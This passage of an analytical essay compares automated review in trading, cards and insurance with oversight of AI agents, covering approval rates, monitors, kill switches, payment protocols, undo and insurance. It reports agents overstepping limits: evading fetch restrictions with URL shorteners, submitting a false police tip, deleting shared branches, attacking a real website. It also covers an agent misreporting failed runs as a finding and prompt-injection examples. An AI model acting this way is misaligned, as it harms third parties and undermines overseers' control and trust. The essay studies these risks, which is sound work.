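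The conditions also tend to occur together. Small decisions are usually numerous and do little harm when they are wrong, and in fast markets the results of a decision arrive quickly. With only five industries and at least as many possible causes, several explanations will fit equally well. Some of the conditions can help explain why automation continued but not why it started, because firms, exchanges and regulators created them afterward. These include many trading limits and the rules that divide card losses between banks and shops.

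The review formula implies that firms stop reviewing decisions when a review costs them more than it saves. This fits every case, but it may be true of any firm that watches its costs, so the real test is a change in the cost of errors while the rest stays much the same. Britain came close to this in 2024, when the refund rule for scams led some banks to bring back human review although transfers were as fast and numerous as before. Online card purchases also support the explanation, since shops often bear the fraud losses and review far more orders than banks do. Neither case is a controlled experiment, and shops also have more time than banks, but both suggest that who pays for a mistake matters at least as much as how quickly the decision has to be made.

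## Whether the same conditions hold for AI agents

Suppose an online shop runs two AI agents. One answers customers who ask for refunds and can issue them for up to $50. The other writes and installs changes to the software that shows prices, takes orders and charges customers. Both agents might use the same language model, but a wrong refund costs the shop at most $50, while a wrong line of code could charge every customer twice.

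With some invented costs, the review formula gives very different answers for the two:

| | Refund agent | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a bad action goes through (L) | $50 | $20,000 |
| Loss from refusing a good one (B) | $20 | $300 |
| Cost of a review (c) | $4 | $100 |
| Review when the chance of a bad action is between | 8% and 80% | 0.5% and 67% |

The refund agent is in much the same position as a card system. It can pay without asking anyone when a request has less than an 8 percent chance of being bad, which probably covers most requests. For refunds of $5 or less, a review is never worth its $4 cost, however doubtful the request.

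The software agent has to be right far more often. If a review costs $100 and serious harm costs $20,000, an engineer should read any change with more than a one-in-200 chance of causing such harm. The $20,000 figure may be too low. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one server while installing new code. For a loss that large, a $100 review is worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is one in 4.6 million.

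No company could measure a risk as small as one serious fault in 4.6 million changes. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below that would take about 14 million changes in a row without a serious fault. About 600 would show only that it is below one in 200.

### More work than people can read

Agents that handle refunds or write software don't have to answer within milliseconds. A customer can wait until tomorrow for a refund, and most software changes can wait until next week. But agents produce work much faster than people can review it. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes and an engineer needs an hour to review it, a software team needs six engineers to keep up with one agent. A bank can't control how many purchases its customers make, but the team decides how many agents to run, so its shortage of reviewers is partly its own choice.

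The best data on how much people check AI agents' actions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with its model Claude. Many were in Claude Code, an agent that writes software. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

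Users who still get these requests approve 93 percent of them, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. As with the signatures of Cigna's doctors, the approval rate alone can't show whether users read what they approve.

Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, and it advises governments not to require approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the approval figures support its advice, because a person who approves almost everything is a weak safeguard.

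People can step in only if they are watching. The longest turns (99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Among companies that build their own agents on Claude, a person had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. This is the reverse of management by exception, in which people are supposed to see the difficult cases. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

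Some coding tools now automate the approval as well. Cursor uses a program called a classifier to check whether actions not covered by its fixed rules are safe. The classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation. The agent can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7 percent of chats interrupt the user. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many harmful actions the classifier let through, which a customer would most need to know.

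### Open-ended actions and the limits on loss

If the refund agent's only tool sends up to $50 back to the card that paid, its choices are nearly as limited as a card system's. If the shop also gives it access to email and the customer database, it can promise things the shop won't honour or send one customer's address to another, and the $50 limit no longer caps the damage.

Most agent actions are easy to reverse. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command), Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent were actions that could not be undone, such as emailing a customer. About 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved. The 73 percent is an upper bound, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. The data are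 about a year old and cover only one company's models.

The 0.8 percent figure is less reassuring for long tasks. If every action had that chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions per task would do something it couldn't undo in 55 percent of its tasks. The real share should be lower, because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and most emails to customers, though irreversible, do no harm. Still, the rate for single actions is a poor guide to how often a whole task includes something that can't be undone.

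Vague instructions can turn a small job into one of these cases. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic now has a classifier to block such commands, whether they come from an honest mistake or from a model pursuing its own goal.

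Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes more serious examples. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

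The shortened URLs matter because a loss limit is useful only if the system can't get around it. An advertising budget stops a bidding program because the program has no other way to spend money. Knight's $2 million limit failed because nobody had connected it to the router, not because the router worked around it. An agent with general tools may find a way around a limit while trying to finish an ordinary task.

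The best-known case involved one of the sensitive forms. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including the Philadelphia police department's page on unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

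Those instructions covered the obvious dangers, but a list of forbidden actions allows everything that isn't on it, and no one can list everything an agent might do on an arbitrary web page. A card system, by contrast, can send only the answers that someone defined beforehand.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because, through no action of Anthropic's, it went to spam and never reached a detective. Card fraud usually comes to light within days or weeks because a cardholder sees the charge, but nobody at the police department had any reason to look for a tip in the spam folder and check whether a machine had written it.

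Even a much more damaging incident may be hard to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during security tests. Reading the transcripts at one minute each would have taken people about 4,000 working years. In the cases found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

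In a follow-up, Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic points out that the models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide what they did and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. That judgement is probably right about the refund agent, but it is poor support for any safeguard that depends on the model recognizing when its actions have real consequences.

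### The cost of judging long work

Feedback on the refund agent would also be one-sided, because customers complain when it wrongly refuses them but not when it gives them $50 they weren't owed. The shop can detect these overpayments cheaply by auditing a random sample of decisions at $4 each.

Longer work is harder to judge. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent means Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes the October round, in which the two best models averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

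Grading takes so long because reviewers have to check the work behind an AI agent's write-up. In one small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave the models too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. A reviewer had to look at the runs to catch the mistake, much as a health insurer's auditors have to look beyond the claim form.

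In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch is one small organization whose work requires an unusual amount of judgment, so its scores would be a poor forecast for the refund agent. They apply better to a software agent that has to decide what a change should accomplish. Tests can quickly show whether new code calculates a total correctly, but they may miss a fault that matters only in circumstances nobody thought to test. In 2005, for example, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg, and it took seven years to learn what that had broken.

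### Copies of one model, and text that gives orders

A customer who fools one refund clerk may not fool the next, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI agent will probably work on all the shop's other copies, and at every other shop that uses the same model with similar instructions. Some randomness in the model's answers helps a little, but a thief can try again. If a thousand people shared a trick that worked, they could take $50,000 from one shop in $50 refunds before anyone noticed.

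*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each firm that adopts it and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judges would. This can happen because firms that share a rule fail together. Banks already run this risk with the fraud models they share.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. One likely reason is that much of their training text overlaps. The models are now old, and some may have seen some of the answers during training.

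But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that models can agree simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 percent. Now suppose that half the cases are easy and neither model gets them wrong, while each is independently wrong on 40 percent of the rest. Both are then wrong on 8 percent of all cases, although neither has influenced the other.

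This is a fair objection to blaming the overlap on how companies train their models, but the cause doesn't matter to a company that wants one model to check another. In the example, the second model still misses 40 percent of the first one's mistakes rather than 20 percent.

Agents have another weakness that the older systems mostly lack, prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so someone who controls the material can write instructions into it. A customer might end a complaint by saying that the manager has already approved a refund on every past order. The software agent might read a comment in someone else's code with instructions to copy the shop's passwords to an outside address.

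Criminals have always studied the systems they want to beat, for example by keeping each purchase just below a review threshold. If an AI agent reads text, they can also write instructions for it to follow. A thief using a stolen card can't do this, because the purchase sends the bank an amount, a merchant type and a location, with no way to add a sentence telling the bank's model to approve. Firms can train models to ignore such instructions, but it is safer to restrict what an agent can do if it obeys one. A refund tool that pays at most $50, and only to the original card, limits the damage even if the agent is tricked.

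### Narrow tasks, tests and better models

The five industries are still a reasonable guide for some agents. The refund agent handles many small, similar cases, and the shop bears most of the cost of its mistakes. If its tools do nothing else, I expect it to lose prior review for the same reasons that routine insurance claims did, with a person seeing only the large or odd requests. Software is easier to check than insurance claims because a company can run new code before customers depend on it. Suppose 4 percent of a coding agent's changes contain a serious fault, and automatic tests catch nine in ten of those. Only about 0.4 percent of the changes that pass are then faulty, which is below the 0.5 percent at which an engineer's review becomes worthwhile, so the tests would make the reviewer unnecessary even if the model did not improve. Anthropic suggests that this ease of checking helps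 explain why software accounted for nearly half of all the agent actions in its sample, and that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance.

The tests have to be independent of the agent for this to work. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can misunderstand the request and make the same mistake in both.

Models are also improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Epoch had to drop the task of making a basic chart from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step,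 a narrow task like card approval, but has not automated the more open-ended work around it.

Agents are further from meeting the 0.5 percent threshold on harder software tasks. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) sets ten problems from companies' private production code, including billing and tax calculations. Fable 5.1 came first in September, resolving 38.8 percent. Newer models may do better, and failed attempts do no damage if tests catch them before they reach customers. But a company that released everything the agent produced would far exceed the threshold if even a small part of those failures were harmful.

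Rapid improvement also makes it harder to gather evidence that an AI agent is safe. Falcon's basic design has lasted for more than thirty years, so banks have had time to learn where it fails. An AI company may replace its best model after a month or two. The shop might spend those months collecting 600 clean changes as evidence that its software agent is safe, then switch to a new model that is better on average but fails in different places. It could keep the old model until it had enough evidence on the new one, but a competitor might switch sooner.

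### Competition and caution

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition of that kind could eventually lead people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, even if no AI seizes power. They observe that economies and states have served human interests fairly well partly because they needed people to work, spend and pay taxes. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Each firm may be acting sensibly, yet people who see where this leads may be unable to stop it, because companies that profit from AI also gain influence over the laws and public attitudes that might restrain them.

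Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Companies can adopt a new model only as fast as they can reorganize around it, and they have good reason to move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems.

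The five industries provide some uncomfortable support for Kulveit and colleagues. A market maker that waited for a person to approve each cancelled quote would lose every race, so no firm can bring back human review on its own, even if the races leave investors worse off. Zillow cut back its reviewers to grow faster, though no deadline forced it to. Cigna's doctors stayed in the process in name only, while the list determined the outcomes. Cigna was under little competitive pressure, but the arrangement saved it money at someone else's expense.

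The same industries offer evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that automation moves people to other work rather than eliminating their role. Airline analysts still adjust forecasts forty years after American automated decisions about its discount seats. Insurers mostly leave injury claims to adjusters, and online shops check a fifth of their orders by hand. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slow where errors cause serious harm should take into account who is harmed. Wrongly refusing medical care harms patients, and that risk slowed Cigna very little. Firms can also misjudge risks to themselves. Knight failed to double-check its installation even though it had more reason to do so than anyone else.

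The record weighs most clearly against the idea that competition makes the loss of review irreversible. When Britain made banks pay for scams, some of them put people back into a payment system built for instant transfers. The rule applied to every bank at once, so no bank lost customers to a less careful rival by complying. This example is small compared with what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it depended on a regulator that could still act independently of the firms it regulated. They expect AI to weaken that independence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like theirs assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption looks safer after the past year, though a political decision could still interrupt that progress.

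People kept their place in these industries mainly by moving up to work the machines couldn't do, such as setting thresholds, writing briefs and correcting forecasts. Agents are now starting on that work as well, so neither side can take much comfort from this history. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which could worsen the shortage of experienced people that Davenport warned about. British banks found staff to speak to their customers faster than a new liability rule could produce engineers who can judge a software change.

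## Spending limits, undo and insurance for AI agents

AI companies, card networks and insurers are trying to give AI agents the kind of loss limits and refund rules that trading and card payments already have. They have made the most progress in shopping, because an agent that pays by card can use existing limits, records and dispute rules.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a water filter for a particular jug, for up to $60, and then goes to bed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, divides the purchase into these steps, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

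1. The agent turns the request into two sets of constraints, one on what it may buy and one on how it may pay. These are called open mandates.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model behind it, shows the customer the constraints and obtains a digital signature. The mandates include the agent's own key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
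3. The agent finds a filter for $48, and the shop signs a record of the order.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact order. A code calculated from the shop's record links the two, so a later change to the item or price would break the match.
5. The company that holds the card details checks the payment against the customer's constraints before it releases anything the agent can pay with. The shop checks the order in the same way.
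6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker and requires the other parties to run their checks in ordinary code. Hidden instructions on a product page might lead the agent to attempt a $90 purchase, but those checks would still block the payment.

One safeguard does depend on the agent, which must not present a second open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. This rule is meant to stop the agent from using one permission for several orders, but a cautious card company would also count the orders itself.

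The checks also can't correct a bad translation in the first step. If the agent turns "a filter for this jug" into "any water filter under $60", an inattentive customer may sign it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes keeping the original request alongside the limits, so that investigators can compare the two. In its example, a request to look for a shirt becomes three rules: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and don't pass purchasing power to another agent.

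Other schemes limit agents in different ways. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a shop receives three signed items that show the network has approved the agent, link the agent to a customer and protect the payment details, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. The protocol that OpenAI built with Stripe uses a payment token, a substitute for the card number, that works only at one shop and for one total. Mastercard's Agent Pay ties its tokens to a registered agent and records what the customer meant to buy.

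### Who pays for the wrong filter

Suppose the $48 filter arrives on time but doesn't fit the jug. The agent stayed within its limits, and the shop sent what the agent ordered.

American law protects customers best against unauthorized payments, but an AI agent's mistaken purchase probably isn't one. FBT Gibbons considers an agent that buys the wrong filter at twice the price. Because the customer gave the agent access to the account, they may have authorized the purchase under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) makes the same point about credit cards, but notes that regulators have not yet applied either definition of an unauthorized payment to AI agents.

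According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The rules don't set a procedure for agent disputes or specify how much weight banks should give this provision. The newsletter TinyFish found no dispute code for agent errors in either Visa's or Mastercard's public guides.

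The customer can still file an ordinary complaint, for example that the goods were not as described. The shop bears that loss by default, unless it can show that the order matched its listing and the customer's instructions. If the listing gave the right size, the shop has a good defence and the customer has to rely on the shop's returns policy. So the rules of 2026 tend to make the customer pay, but the result may depend on which complaint the customer makes and what records the shop has.

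Those records are often missing. Chargeflow also says most consent records don't reach merchants automatically. The signed mandates could show what the customer allowed, but AP2 leaves it to others to decide how to use them in a dispute. Even a record of the limits may not settle the dispute, because people can agree on the limit and still disagree about what the customer wanted. In TinyFish's example, an agent with permission to spend "under $500 at travel merchants" books the wrong flight.

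The company that made the agent usually owes nothing under the card rules. Under the terms of its payment service, as Chargeflow describes them, OpenAI does not fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. Link, Stripe's digital wallet, may refund up to $500 per purchase for problems such as a duplicate charge or a payment the customer never approved. If the agent chose the wrong product, Link gives no refund and tells the customer to contact the agent's maker.

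This is a poor way to get better agents because, unlike the chip-card rules, it leaves the loss with the side that can do least to prevent it. An AI company can reduce misread requests across all its customers, while a single customer can do little except write clearer requests. But a company that refunded every disappointing purchase would also be paying for customers' vague instructions and changes of mind.

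American Express' *The next generation of commerce* proposes a compromise. In April 2026, the company promised to cover eligible American credit-card customers when a registered agent departs from a purchase request they approved. The customer must first try to return the item. Amex can reject claims about requests that nobody can verify, such as one for the "best" hotel. It would cover a water filter that doesn't fit the customer's jug if the approved request named the jug, but perhaps not if the request said only "water filter".

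A card company can afford such a promise only if agents are accurate. Suppose agents get 2 percent of purchases wrong, and customers can return half of those for a full refund. The card company would pay for the other half, or about $1 for every $100 spent if the mistakes are of average size. That is about twenty times what card fraud cost American issuers in 2014, which Horan estimated at about 5 cents per $100.

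All these protections depend on the agent paying by card. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent can also pay in stablecoins (digital tokens usually tied to the dollar) through systems such as Coinbase's x402, which gives customers no right to reverse a payment.

### OpenAI's Dots ask before they buy

In December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Three weeks earlier, it had launched its payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, for US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check in which the customer sees the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval, and the token hides the real card number from both the agent and the shop.

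This is prior review, which simplifies most disputes. If the screen showed the wrong filter and the customer approved it, the mistake is partly the customer's. Chargeflow says the Wallet asks again if an important detail changes. But a customer who sees twenty correct orders in a row may approve the next one without reading it, as many users of coding agents probably do.

*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects customers eventually to hand over purchases entirely to an agent, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Those limits will then matter much more than they do now. A limit of $200 a week caps the loss at $200 only if somebody notices the bad purchases within the week. If nobody checks for three months, the agent could waste about $2,600.

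Companies have little experience with AI agents that spend money. Fortune described the use of shopping agents as relatively limited in April 2026. In July, Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases across Europe, but TinyFish counted only four merchants. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

### Undoing what an agent has done

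An online shop's software agent changes code and records, and has to restore them if something goes wrong. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for relying on this kind of undo. It argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code for it in advance. Its system lets the agent act, shows the user what happened and offers to reverse it. For actions that can't be reversed, the system limits beforehand what the agent can access.

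Software companies had most of the necessary tools already:

- Version history keeps the earlier copies of a file, so that someone can restore one.
- With staged changes, the agent prepares its work but nothing takes effect until a person or a test accepts it.
- On a test copy, the agent works with a duplicate of the shop's database while customers use the real one.
- A compensating action cancels the effect of an earlier one. If the agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund the second charge.

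Once an action has affected something outside the shop's own computers, a compensating action is often the only way to undo it, and it rarely puts everything back. For example, a refund may arrive after the customer has already paid an overdraft fee.

Even inside the shop, restoring an old version can do damage. Suppose the agent corrupts the order database at 9:00 and an engineer notices at 9:45. If the engineer restores the copy from just before 9:00, the shop loses every genuine order placed in the next 45 minutes. Someone has to find those orders and enter them again, much as an exchange that cancels one trade may have to deal with all the trades that followed from it.

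Undo can also make an agent more successful. STRATUS, a 2025 system from researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM, repairs faults in cloud computing services. If a repair makes things worse, the system reverses it and tries something else. In two sets of tests, it fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. Those agents differed in other ways too, so undo may account for only part of the gain. The success rate also doesn't measure the share of an agent's own mistakes that someone can reverse.

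Nobody can undo a message once someone has read it, recover a customer list after strangers have copied it, or get back money a thief has already moved on. For these actions, a delay can partly replace an undo button. If the shop holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, it can withdraw a bad one during that time, provided that a person or program is checking them. A ten-minute delay would not have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic found after 72 days.

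### Thirty-five seconds to stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central kill switch for research models, which stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A separate monitoring model reads the research model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly. When the job next requests output, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and refuse if it doesn't. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the delay comes from stored copies of these permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

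If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers reject every request. The card networks' stand-in systems can still approve payments during a failure, because a customer at a till can't wait for engineers to fix a fault the way a research job can.

An agent that acts every two seconds would take 17 or 18 more actions in 35 seconds, and a thousand copies would take 17,500. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, about 140 of the copies' actions could not be undone. A single action can also do damage before the halt begins, such as sending a customer list to a stranger, and a program the agent has started on someone else's server may keep running after the model stops.

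Still, stopping within 35 seconds would have greatly reduced Knight Capital's loss. Its router lost about $170,000 a second on average, so the firm would have lost about $6 million in that time. But OpenAI's 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to act, and Knight's staff took far longer than that to work out what to stop.

The likely harm during that time also depends on what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research, but a Dot shopping for a customer has to reach the outside world. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to Dots, because Control Room covers research jobs and OpenAI uses separate controls for its public services.

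### Why insurers are cautious

A shop that can't prevent or reverse an agent's mistake may want insurance against it. Many business policies didn't mention AI, which left it unclear whether they covered an agent's errors. Some insurers now explicitly exclude them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It rules out claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

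Other insurers see a market in covering AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent, but it might not cover one disastrous answer from a chatbot that is still 95 percent accurate, even though a shop using the chatbot may fear that most.

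Insurers usually set prices from years of past claims, but AI agents have little claims history. If 300 shops went a year without a claim, the insurer could conclude only that each shop's annual risk of a claim is probably below 1 percent. The fair price for covering a $100,000 loss could then be anything from almost nothing to $1,000 a year. By the time the insurer has a second year of data, the shops will probably be using different models.

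Shared models are a bigger problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, about ten shops will claim in a typical year and almost never more than 20, so $2 million would cover the claims in nearly every year. If all the shops use the same model and any fault hits them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million about once a century. The average cost is $1 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs fifty times as much money available in the second. It could limit how many customers it covers on any one model. It could also cap its total payments, but then each shop would recover only part of its loss if they all claimed at once.

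Insurance also gives the shop in the earlier example less reason to check its agent's work. Without insurance, the shop should have an engineer review any change with more than a 0.5 percent chance of a serious fault. If a policy pays everything above the first $1,000, a $100 review saves the shop money only when that chance is above 10 percent. The insurer would then pay for faults that the shop used to catch, so it would have good reason to make human review a condition of the policy.
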